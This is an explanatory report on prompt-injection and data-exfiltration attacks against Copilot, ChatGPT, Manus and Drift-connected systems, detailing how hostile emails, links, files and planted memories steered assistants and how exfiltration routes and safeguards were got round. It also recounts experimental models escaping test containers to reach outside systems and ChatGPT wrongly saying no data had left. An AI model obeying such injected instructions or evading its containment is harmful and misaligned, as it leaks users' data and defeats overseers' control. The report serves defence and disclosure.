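In Reprompt and CoSnitch, the two attacks on the consumer version, the attacker sent a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site and didn't need an email in the victim's inbox. Many AI services let a link include a question, which appears in the input box when the page opens. With Reprompt, Copilot ran that text as soon as the page loaded, in the victim's logged-in session.

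This defeats defences that separate the user's words from outside content, because the attacker's text arrives as the user's input. The classifier and the labels both target instructions in material the assistant has fetched. In Reprompt, nothing showed the model that the request came from anyone but the user. The mistake was in the page, which treated text in a web address as the user's request. If a page waits for the user to press Enter, the user at least has a chance to read the text first.

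The attack used Copilot's ability to fetch web pages to send the data out. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes two safeguards on that ability. Copilot usually opened an address only when given a plausible reason, so the researchers gave it a misleading story. It also altered sensitive data in the address, but only in the first request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request and sent it intact in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

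The attacker's server could also answer each request with the next instruction. Copilot sent the victim's name, then the time, the location and a summary of the last conversation, and the attacker could choose each new question based on the earlier answers. Most of these requests did not appear in the original link, so inspecting it would not have revealed them. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the tab. Varonis did not need any connected accounts for this, and the workplace version of Copilot was not affected.

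Varonis discovered CoSnitch by questioning Copilot about itself. Copilot replied that a link could not run a request without the user, and explained why. The researchers based each new question on the last explanation, until Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that had once made links run automatically, along with the protections meant to disable it. They built a link with that setting, and it ran automatically. Copilot's answers gave the researchers something to test, but the test was stronger evidence because models often describe their own software inaccurately.

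By this time a link on its own only filled in the question, and the user had to press Enter. The hidden setting removed that step. Copilot then searched the victim's connected accounts, put the results in a web address and fetched it. In one trial the researchers retrieved the text of a Gmail message that contained a password. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) stresses that Gmail and its permissions worked correctly. The user had authorised Copilot to read the mail, and the platform treated any request to do so as the user's.

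CoSnitch included a separate flaw in Copilot's memory feature. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, the model could save the attacker's text as a lasting memory while returning a normal summary. Changing the password or logging out everywhere does not remove the memory, because it is part of the account's settings and does not expire. In one demonstration, Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. The effect is modest, but a user has little reason to suspect a page they summarised weeks ago.

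Varonis writes about the danger to companies, but Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* finds that CoSnitch appears limited to the consumer version. Employees could still be exposed if they connect accounts to it. CoSnitch resembles Reprompt, but Varonis reported it in December 2025, before Microsoft finished fixing Reprompt in January 2026, so the resemblance is not evidence that the fix failed. The second automatic link stayed usable for about seven months after Microsoft had dealt with the first.

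### Bing as a relay, and what the browser rule cannot stop

SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also began with a malicious link. Copilot's search page for company data treated the search text in the link as instructions. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised to find this flaw in the business product, which has additional safeguards. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image.

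Microsoft had a control against this as well, which wrapped Copilot's answers so that the browser would show any page code as plain text. But Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, and the wrapping happened only when the answer was complete. The browser therefore requested the image before the wrapping was applied. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Varonis recommends cleaning each part of an answer as the browser displays it.

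The content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker directly, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing has a feature that fetches a picture from a given address and searches the web for similar ones. The browser sent Bing the address of an image on the attacker's server, and Bing's computers requested the image, passing along the stolen email title. A title alone can be damaging because many services put login codes in email titles. Varonis adds that the same method could reach meeting notes, salary files and anything else the employee can open, which may include files the company never meant to share with that employee.

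Aim Labs included Bing on the list in its account of EchoLeak, a year before SearchLeak became public. Whatever Microsoft changed about Teams in 2025, it left a similar relay in place. This flaw is called server-side request forgery, and it is far older than AI assistants. It caused a leak here because a model could now put private data in the address.

The browser rule stopped the simplest form of both attacks, so the researchers had to find a relay. But the entries on Microsoft's list covered whole servers, and a single function on one of them that fetches an address given in the request is enough to get around the rule. Other teams build and change those functions, probably without thinking of Copilot's answers. A policy can allow only one folder of a server, which would shut out many such functions but require more upkeep and break some pictures.

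Reddy and Gujral mention another way to block the leak: a proxy, a server that downloads images on the browser's behalf. This would hide the user's browser from the attacker, but the proxy would still request the address, which contains the data. Teams and Bing were in effect proxies. A proxy helps only if it refuses addresses the model has composed, for instance by accepting only images whose exact address appeared in a source document before the model read anything private. It would be simpler for Copilot not to load outside images at all.

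Even a perfect list would cover only the browser's requests. Copilot's web fetch, which carried the data out in Reprompt and CoSnitch, runs on Microsoft's servers, where the browser's rules don't apply.

### Three exits in ReLeak

Aim Security became part of the network security company Cato Networks in September 2025, and its researchers now work as Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 they presented three new zero-click chains against the workplace Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes as a sequel to EchoLeak. Much as in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email, the employee asked Copilot for something ordinary, and the model followed the instructions in the email. Microsoft's classifier again failed to stop the attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, which automates part of the search for wording that works.

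The chains differ in how the data left:

- **An image fetched through Bing.** Copilot put the data into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image by way of Bing, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. Cato reported this in the summer of 2026, weeks after Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fixed. Infosecurity Magazine does not specify which Bing function was involved, so Microsoft may have closed one relay and missed another on the same site.
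- **A file that a background service opened.** Copilot created a document with the data hidden in a link inside it, and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's own systems process new files there, and in doing so they requested the link. The researchers repeated this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. In Cato's tests the requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, although the user had not opened the file, according to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*.
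- **The code container.** Microsoft's documentation described Copilot's container as closed to outgoing traffic, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes, but the researchers found ways round the restriction, and a Python program that Copilot ran there sent the data straight to their server. Researchers have found leaks in ChatGPT's containers too.

Each of the three was enough by itself, and Cato did not demonstrate all of them in a single attack. The file route is the hardest to anticipate. The answer on the screen can be harmless, the browser makes no suspicious request, and the data goes out after the user has moved on. A company that watched Copilot's conversations closely could miss the leak, because the request comes from Microsoft's file-processing system. Any check on links in Copilot's answers would also have to cover links in its files.

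The obvious fix for the container is to block its outgoing connections at the network, where a program running inside cannot change the rules. Containers can have other flaws, though. In 2026, Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of a data-security company, separately used a malicious document to break out of Copilot's container and reach the machine that hosted it.

### Dates and severity scores

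For each chain, the table lists the way in, the way out and the fix. Varonis does not say when SearchLeak was reported, but OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the flaw's CVE number was reserved on 30 April 2026, so Microsoft probably knew of it by then. The dates for Reprompt and the score for EchoLeak come from The Next Web, and the score for CoSnitch comes from TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

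| Chain | Version | Way in | Way out | Reported | Fixed | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Workplace | Email | Image, through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 |
| Reprompt | Consumer | Link | Copilot's web fetch | August 2025 | January 2026 | No score given by Varonis |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Workplace | Link | Image, through Bing | Not published | By 4 June 2026 | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) |
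| CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301 | Consumer | Link; web page for the memory flaw | Copilot's web fetch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 8.8 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Workplace | Email | Image, through Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Not yet public |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Workplace | Email | File opened by a background service | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Not yet public |
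| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Workplace | Email | Code container | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |

SearchLeak has two scores because Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagree about whether the victim has to do anything. Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and agreed on everything else. An attacker can reach the flaw over the network, needs no special rights and faces little complexity. The attacker can read confidential data but cannot change or destroy it.

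The score for a flaw like this is the sum of two numbers, one for impact and one for how easy the attack is, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact number is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The ease number is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U, where U is 0.62 if a user has to take part and 0.85 if not. With Microsoft's value of 0.62, the ease number is 2.84 and the total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. With the database's value of 0.85, the ease number is 3.89 and the total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. This moves the flaw from medium to high severity.

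Microsoft's value fits the attack that Varonis published, in which the victim has to click a link. The database probably based its value on the public description, which mentions neither a link nor a click. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a partly automated analysis of the same record, suggested that the attack arrived by email or shared document, but said that the user's role in the attack needed checking.

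Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes SearchLeak's "critical" label to Varonis, but the label comes from Microsoft. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw "Critical" but scores it 6.5, because the company assigns severity labels separately from the scoring formula. Sorted by score, SearchLeak would rank well below the other flaws. Yet the attack needs only one click on a genuine Microsoft address, and the score cannot reflect how many files the employee who clicks can open.

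### Too little progress, or every hole closed?

Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" at Microsoft since EchoLeak. The best evidence is that the attack still begins in much the same way. More than a year after the EchoLeak repair, a stranger's email could still get past the same kind of classifier and steer the workplace Copilot. One of the three ways to get data out was again an image sent through a trusted Microsoft service. Cato also argues that each new ability gives attackers who exploit the old weakness another way to get data out, and the file and container routes support this. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from a gloomy verdict, but the attacks worked regardless of its opinion.

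Microsoft fixed all five chains by the day the researchers published them. It made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and nobody has reported a victim. The container flaw in ReLeak took between four and seven weeks from report to repair, compared with about four months for EchoLeak, but CoSnitch took more than eight months.

The number of published flaws is a poor guide to whether Copilot is getting safer. More people are looking for flaws, AI agents now help them, and Microsoft, for transparency, assigns CVE numbers to cloud flaws that need no action from customers. SafeBreach lists no CVE number for Google's notification flaw in Gemini. The five chains also don't include every published Copilot flaw. Besides the container break-out, Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws in both versions, which Microsoft has since patched.

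The absence of known victims is only partly reassuring. Microsoft can search its own records for requests that match a reported attack, and it had months to do so for each chain. But companies would struggle to notice such a theft themselves, because the requests came from Copilot, Bing or Teams, and Varonis points out that a planted memory leaves no entry that security software would flag. An attacker using an unreported variant would be even harder to find.

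Microsoft also failed to close at least one reported flaw outside the five chains. The researcher Håkon Måløy found that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot halve every financial figure in a new report and copy the hidden text into it. If an employee then used that report as a source, the same thing happened to the next one. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that Microsoft first blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model. The day after that upgrade, Måløy got the full attack to work on a still newer model, GPT-5.6, with modified instructions. It still worked on 28 July 2026, 144 days after the flaw was reported.

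An attacker can replace a blocked wording with another, and a newer model may follow the same instructions. The leaks were easier to repair because Microsoft could block the route the data took out, whether or not the model still obeyed the email. In Måløy's attack, no data leaves. The damage is in the document the employee asked for, which Copilot has to be able to write.

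## ChatGPT: connected Gmail, memory and code containers

ChatGPT users can connect Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub, Microsoft Teams and similar services, so OpenAI has the same problem as Microsoft. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the security companies Radware and Check Point published four attacks that got private data out of ChatGPT. Radware's two attacks relied on ChatGPT's ability to open web pages. Check Point's two started in the code container, which OpenAI had described as unable to contact the internet directly.

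### A leak from OpenAI's own servers

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT in which the model researches a question by itself, searching the web and any connected accounts, and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how a single email could make it leak the contents of an inbox without the user clicking on anything. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking message with instructions hidden in its formatting, for example in tiny type or in white text on a white background. When an employee later asks Deep Research to summarise the day's mail, it reads the hidden text, collects names, addresses and similar details from other messages, and opens the attacker's web address with those details added to it.

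ShadowLeak is an example of server-side exfiltration, because the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's cloud, where the agent runs. The employee's device handled neither the stolen data nor the attacker's address, so security software on the device had nothing to detect. The connection also never crossed the company's network, so the company's list of permitted websites could not block it. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the employee's browser loaded an image, so the data passed through the employee's computer and the company's network. Copilot's web fetch also leaked data from the server side in Reprompt and CoSnitch.

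An investigator at the company could find the hostile email in the mailbox, and perhaps a record that ChatGPT had read the employee's mail. That record would be weak evidence of an attack, because the employee had authorised ChatGPT to read the mail. The best evidence would be the outgoing request, but only OpenAI and the attacker could have recorded it. Radware advises companies to log every action an agent takes, but when the agent runs in OpenAI's cloud, they can log only what OpenAI passes on to them. Radware also calls the attack impossible to prevent. That is true for the employee, who never gets a chance to refuse, but the employer could have prevented it by leaving Gmail unconnected.

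The hidden instructions worked in about half of Radware's runs when they were simple and used a plain web address. The researchers then made the instructions sound urgent and chose an address that looked like a staff directory for compliance checks, and the success rate rose considerably. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a separate technical post, gives 100% for the well-crafted version. Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent* reports that the researchers also got the agent to encode the data before sending it, which made it look harmless. OpenAI had trained the agent to resist requests like these, but its resistance depended on how suspicious a request looked, which the attacker controlled.

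One defence is to strip hidden text from emails before the model reads them. Security Affairs' *ShadowLeak* quotes Radware's view that this is valuable but far less effective than continuously comparing the agent's actions with what the user originally wanted. Radware's doubt about stripping is reasonable, because an attacker can also put instructions in visible text that people rarely read, such as a footer or the end of a long thread. Google's Action Safety Agent makes a similar comparison between actions and the user's request. Radware had a commercial interest in this advice, since it was recruiting testers for its own agent-protection product at the time.

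Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes researchers' findings to companies. OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September, and Radware published its findings on 18 September.

### Choosing among ready-made addresses

Eight days later, Radware's *ZombieAgent* (January 2026) reported a way round the new protection. It explains that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses. ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add something. This blocked ShadowLeak, which worked by adding private data to an address. Like Google's rules on which addresses Gemini can open, the protection does not depend on recognising a hostile email.

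But the model could still choose which addresses to open. Radware's new email listed complete addresses on the attacker's server, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT followed the email's instructions, found a piece of private information and opened the addresses that spelled it out, one character at a time. The attacker's server received the information as a sequence of requests, although ChatGPT never altered an address.

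The rule failed because a choice carries information even if none of the options contains private data. Picking one item from a list of N conveys log₂ N bits. A list of 26 letters, 10 digits and a space has 37 entries, so each request conveys about 5.2 bits, or one character. To keep the characters in order, Radware also gave each one a separate address for each position. That takes 36 addresses per position for the letters and digits, or 360 for ten characters. An email with a list that long would look strange, but Radware notes in the same report that an attacker can hide text where the user won't see it.

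Capping the number of requests would limit how much data an attacker could steal. Five requests, each to one of 37 addresses, convey about 26 bits, or five characters, which is enough for a four-digit code but too little for most full names. Doubling the list would add only one bit per request. Under a stricter rule, the assistant would open an address that arrived in an email only if the user asked for that link. This would stop ZombieAgent, but it would also prevent the assistant from following the links in a newsletter while summarising it.

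OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, according to Radware, which does not describe the change. The fix came 81 days after the first report, compared with about seven weeks for ShadowLeak, although Radware had sent an improved version of the attack with a 100% success rate within three days and Bugcrowd had reproduced it a day after that. Even if OpenAI restricts how ChatGPT opens pages, data can leave by other routes. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a since-patched flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web-page code that let chat data out even in OpenAI's restricted mode.

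Radware also showed how the attack could spread. The instructions in the email made ChatGPT collect other people's addresses from the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. Nassi and colleagues had only inferred that this kind of worm would work against Gemini. In Radware's version, the attacker's server sends the emails, so letting ChatGPT read mail but not send it doesn't stop the spread. The recipients are also likely to work at the same company as the user and use the same tools.

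Radware's ZombieAgent report describes demonstrations, although some retellings treat them as a theft that happened. The report names no victims and shows that Radware told OpenAI privately and published only after the fix. Radware's ShadowLeak advisory doesn't mention any victims either. The lack of reported victims is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that leaves traces on the victim's side, because a company whose data had leaked this way would probably not have noticed. OpenAI could have searched its own records for the pattern, but neither report mentions such a search.

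### Why a planted instruction survives a new conversation

A hostile email normally affects only the conversation in which the model reads it, because a new chat starts without the email's text. A note planted in memory carries over into later chats until someone deletes it, as it did in Copilot, because the platform supplies stored memories to the model. Memory is on by default in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT itself can create, edit and delete the notes.

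OpenAI had anticipated part of this danger and set two limits. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat, so an attacker could not plant a note in memory directly through an email. ChatGPT also could not open web addresses that an attacker placed in memory, so planting a note alone was not enough to send data out.

Radware got past both. The ban on mixing memory with connectors applied in only one order, so ChatGPT could still read memory first and then use a connector. An uploaded file doesn't count as a connector, so text in a file could change memory. The attacker sends the victim a harmless-looking file, and the victim uploads it to ChatGPT once. Instructions in the file make ChatGPT store two rules in memory. One is to look up an email with a certain subject whenever the user writes a message, and to do what the email says. The other is to save any sensitive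 information the user shares.

From then on, every message sets off the same steps. ChatGPT reads the stored rule, fetches the attacker's email through the Gmail connector, carries out the theft described there and only then answers the user. The web addresses come from the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory does not apply. Both limits worked as OpenAI had designed them, but the attack got past them because neither accounted for where the stored rule had come from.

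Keeping the full instructions in an email also lets the attacker change them by sending a new message with the same subject. A user checking the saved memories would find an odd rule about an email, but no list of suspicious addresses. Starting a new chat or deleting the file would not stop the theft. Disconnecting Gmail would stop this version, since the rule depends on the connector, but the planted notes would remain.

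Some of those notes can do harm even if no data leaves. Radware altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave misleading and harmful medical advice. Limiting web addresses or connectors would not prevent this. The user would have to notice the false entry, or the platform would have to ask for approval before a file could change a memory.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to extract private information from users' memories and to make an attack persist.

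### Name lookups as a way out of the container

ChatGPT uses its code container for jobs such as analysing a spreadsheet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirms that the container could not make ordinary internet connections, as OpenAI had intended. But it could still look up domain names, and that was enough to get data out.

Before a program contacts a website, it requests the site's numerical address from a name server. If that server does not have the address, the lookup system passes the request on until it reaches the server responsible for the domain. The domain's owner can run that server and read every request that arrives. A program in the container could put private data into a name under the attacker's domain and request its address. The lookup system then delivered the name, with the data in it, to the attacker, even though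 the program never connected to that address.

Security specialists call this DNS tunnelling, after the domain name system, and it is much older than AI assistants. A domain name can have at most 253 characters, so the data travels in small pieces. A language model makes this limit less of an obstacle because it can reduce a long document to the few lines an attacker wants.

Unlike ShadowLeak, this attack needed the victim to bring the attacker's text into the chat, for example by pasting in a prompt the attacker had written. People often copy prompts from websites and forums, and Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise one as a trick for unlocking paid features, so that strange-looking text in it would not seem out of place. Once the attacker's text was in the chat, any later message or uploaded file could leak.

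The other way was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with someone's own instructions and files for others to use. The victim only had to open it and start talking. Check Point built one that acted as a personal doctor. The test user uploaded laboratory results, described some symptoms and received a normal-looking assessment, while the patient's name and the assessment went to Check Point's server. OpenAI does not give the makers of custom GPTs access to individual users' conversations, so the attack bypassed a protection that users may rely on when they share medical details.

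When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. The model had information only about how the container was supposed to work and could not see the network traffic, so its answer was poor evidence, however confident it sounded.

When a custom GPT uses what OpenAI calls an Action to contact an outside service, the user sees the destination and the data and decides whether to allow it. A name lookup did not trigger this confirmation step. Check Point adds that the model treated the container as unable to send data, so it did not resist the lookups as transfers. A control at the edge of the network would have applied to the lookups too, because it does not depend on assumptions about what a program can do.

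The attacker could also use the channel to send short commands into the container, inside the replies to the lookups. A program there would run them and send back the results, which gave the attacker direct control of the container's Linux system. The commands and results never appeared in the chat, so the model's safety checks did not apply to them.

Check Point published its account on 30 March 2026. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February. Check Point does not say what OpenAI changed. A container that needs no outside domain names could have DNS lookups turned off, and one that needs a few could be limited to a fixed list. Cato later found a way out of Copilot's container as well.

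### One package store for every account

A container also has to keep one person's data away from another's. OpenAI had a smaller version of this problem in 2024, when each user had a separate container but all the custom GPTs a person used shared it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* showed that one GPT could read or overwrite files the user had given to another. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

In *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published on 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research described a flaw that crossed the boundary between accounts. Programs often need packages, which are ready-made code that developers normally download from the internet. ChatGPT's containers have no open connection, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal store that ran on JFrog Artifactory. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but all of them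 could contact the store.

Users can attach labels to items in the store. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials in each container allowed it to change some of these labels as well as read them. Check Point wrote a label from one account and read it from another moments later. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that data too long for one label could be split across several. Accounts that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore pass data to each other through the store.

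An attacker could use the noticeboard to send instructions to someone else's assistant, but only after getting an initial instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do that: a prompt that the victim pastes, a shared conversation that the victim opens and continues, or a custom GPT.

After that, the victim only had to send one ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, checked the store for a command, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker's own ChatGPT session to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, the command was to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The attacker needed no password, and no outside server because the data could reach the other account without leaving OpenAI's systems.

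The container's isolation could not protect the mail, because the model could both read Gmail through the connector and run programs in the container. The more services the victim had connected, the more the attacker could ask for. Even if the victim had connected none, the attacker could still reach the conversation and any files in the container.

Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared with the answer, but only after ChatGPT had read the victim's mail. A victim who had asked about something unrelated might have wondered why the label was there, but could no longer prevent the theft. eSecurity Planet recommends OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app performs an action. If the setting covers reading mail, it could have exposed this attack, because a request to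 use Gmail would look out of place in a chat about something else. But a user who regularly asks ChatGPT about email might approve the request without thinking about it.

OpenAI shut down the package store involved, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. This particular method would have failed from the start if the containers had only been able to read from the store. Under least privilege, they would not have had permission to label packages, because installing a package does not require it.

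Read-only access would not make such a store harmless, though. IlSoftware.it compares Check Point's finding with an incident OpenAI described in August 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, experimental OpenAI models ran in containers meant to limit their access to the internet and to one another. The models used the same make of package store to exchange messages, and later found ways to make it send internet requests for them. Their activity eventually reached part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was no outside attacker, and the models used different flaws from those Check Point found.

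A service that fetches things from the internet on request can act as a relay, as Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot. A safer store would hold only packages that OpenAI had already approved and would not fetch new ones for containers, but ChatGPT could not use a package until someone added it. Giving each account its own store would separate the accounts, but it would not stop a store from passing requests to the outside.

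### Email text that ran as a program

Check Point's attacks required the victim to paste a prompt, continue a shared chat or open a custom GPT. In Salt Labs' test of the agent Manus in the autumn of 2026, an encoded email was enough to get code running before the safeguard against hidden instructions warned the user. TechRadar reports that the researchers tried several encodings and succeeded with a rare way of writing JavaScript. Manus seems to have been trying to decode the message to display it.

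Salt Labs ran only a single harmless statement and took no data. The test is still serious, because someone who can run code no longer needs the model to carry out each step. The attacker's next steps depend on what the server can reach, including files, credentials and network connections. A strict container would have limited any damage even after the safeguard failed.

A warning this late, like the Gmail label in ChatGPT, can only help the user clean up after the attack. To prevent the attack, the check has to finish before the program starts, and it has to apply to what the agent is about to do, whatever the email looks like. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug-bounty programme.

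## Attacks with real victims: stolen Drift tokens and Meta's support assistant

Researchers discovered the flaws in Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody has reported a theft that used them. But criminals have attacked other AI products. In August 2025 thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent for company websites, to copy customer records from hundreds of organisations. In the spring of 2026 hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, possibly as many as 20,225. Neither attack relied on instructions hidden in an email or a web page.

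### One supplier's tokens, hundreds of customers

Businesses put Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, on their websites to talk to visitors and find potential buyers. It connects to a business's other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Businesses could also connect Slack or a mailbox in Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail. Drift held access tokens for these connections.

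Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate and published the findings on its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They also took secrets, the keys and passwords that programs use to log in to one another. They then got into Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections.

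From 8 to 18 August the thieves used the tokens to query Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they exported large volumes of data, then searched it for passwords and for keys to services such as Amazon's cloud. They probably stole the customer records to break into more systems. On 9 August they also read email in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. At each company, they could open only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift.

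Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". Both descriptions can be true because 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers, and Google's figure may include organisations that lost nothing.

The thieves used a Python program to send requests directly to Salesforce, targeting one organisation after another. Salesforce accepted the requests because the stolen tokens were valid, so the thieves did not have to deceive Drift's model. An injection classifier or a confirmation prompt would not have stopped them, because neither checks requests sent directly to Salesforce.

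The theft matters for assistants because their platforms hold the same kind of token for every connected inbox. An attacker who steals the stored tokens gets access to all the users at once, whereas prompt injection has to reach each user and may fail. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

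CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. The secrets they found in the code may have let them into Amazon's cloud, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published a minute-by-minute account of the theft. The thieves first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August. Over the next two days they listed the types of record it held, counted accounts and users, and looked up Salesforce's request limits, which Cloudflare thinks helped them avoid detection.

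They returned on 16 August to count the support cases. The next day they exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

The export contained customers' contact details and their correspondence with support staff, but no attachments. Some customers had pasted passwords or keys into their messages, though Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program use a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced all of them and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

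Email holds similar secrets. The software company Elastic had connected one inbox to Drift, which could read messages but not send them. Elastic found a few messages there with credentials that may still have worked, and warned the customers concerned.

### Switching the tokens off

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Google says the attacks then stopped. The attackers had stolen Cloudflare's data three days earlier, and Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August.

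Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Anyone who did gave Drift a new token before investigators knew how the thieves got the old ones. There is no evidence that the thieves took any of the new tokens, but CyberScoop reports that Salesforce disabled the connection a week later.

Salesloft wrongly told customers who hadn't linked Drift to Salesforce that the theft did not affect them. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had accessed Workspace mailboxes. It revoked the tokens involved and cut off Drift's access to Workspace. The thieves had used the tokens on 9 August, so some apparently stayed valid for almost three weeks.

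Salesloft then replaced the central keys that Drift uses to identify itself to other services, which invalidated the affected tokens. This did not help customers who had connected using their own API keys, which only they could revoke. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

### What would have limited the theft

Cloudflare advises companies to give outside applications only the access they need, and never to connect them through an administrator's account. A chat agent that passes on enquiries, for example, could be allowed to create new support cases but not to export old ones, which would have left the thieves little to read. Even read-only access can be too much, however. At Elastic, it kept the thieves from sending email in the company's name but still exposed the credentials in an inbox.

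Short-lived access tokens would have given only limited protection. They often expire within hours, but platforms usually also hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that they exchange for new access tokens. Salesloft had to revoke both kinds, and if the thieves had both, the short life of the access tokens would hardly have slowed them. With only a short-lived access token, they could not have spent five days studying Cloudflare's system before the export. But the export took only three minutes, so thieves who knew the token would soon expire could have skipped most of the preparation. Without refresh tokens, they would have had more trouble working through hundreds of organisations in ten days.

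Storing the tokens separately from their encryption keys could have reduced the number of victims the most. If Drift had encrypted each customer's tokens with a different key, and kept the keys in a system that only the working connector could use, a copy of the token store would have been useless. An intruder who controlled the connector itself could still have requested tokens, though probably one customer at a time and with more risk of discovery. Salesloft has not published how Drift stored its tokens, so it may have had some of these protections already. Separation did work for Salesloft's main sales application, which ran apart from Drift. Mandiant found evidence only of limited reconnaissance there.

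The identity-management company Okta also used Drift, and the same thieves tried to get into its Salesforce data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company found the failed attempts in its logs. The attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Drift's servers use a known set of addresses, and the thieves were connecting from somewhere else.

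Few companies do this. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting such limits is slow manual work that needs help from every supplier, and Okta says many online services don't offer the option.

A token can also be restricted to the program that requested it. The program must prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, includes this method in its security guidance for OAuth, the standard behind most connector tokens. The method would have stopped the Drift thieves only if they had not also copied the key, which they may have been able to do because they were inside the environment where Drift ran.

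In late October 2025 attackers used the same method again, stealing tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) puts the number of affected organisations at more than 200. Okta was a Gainsight customer as well, and the same restrictions protected it.

### The missing check in Meta's support assistant

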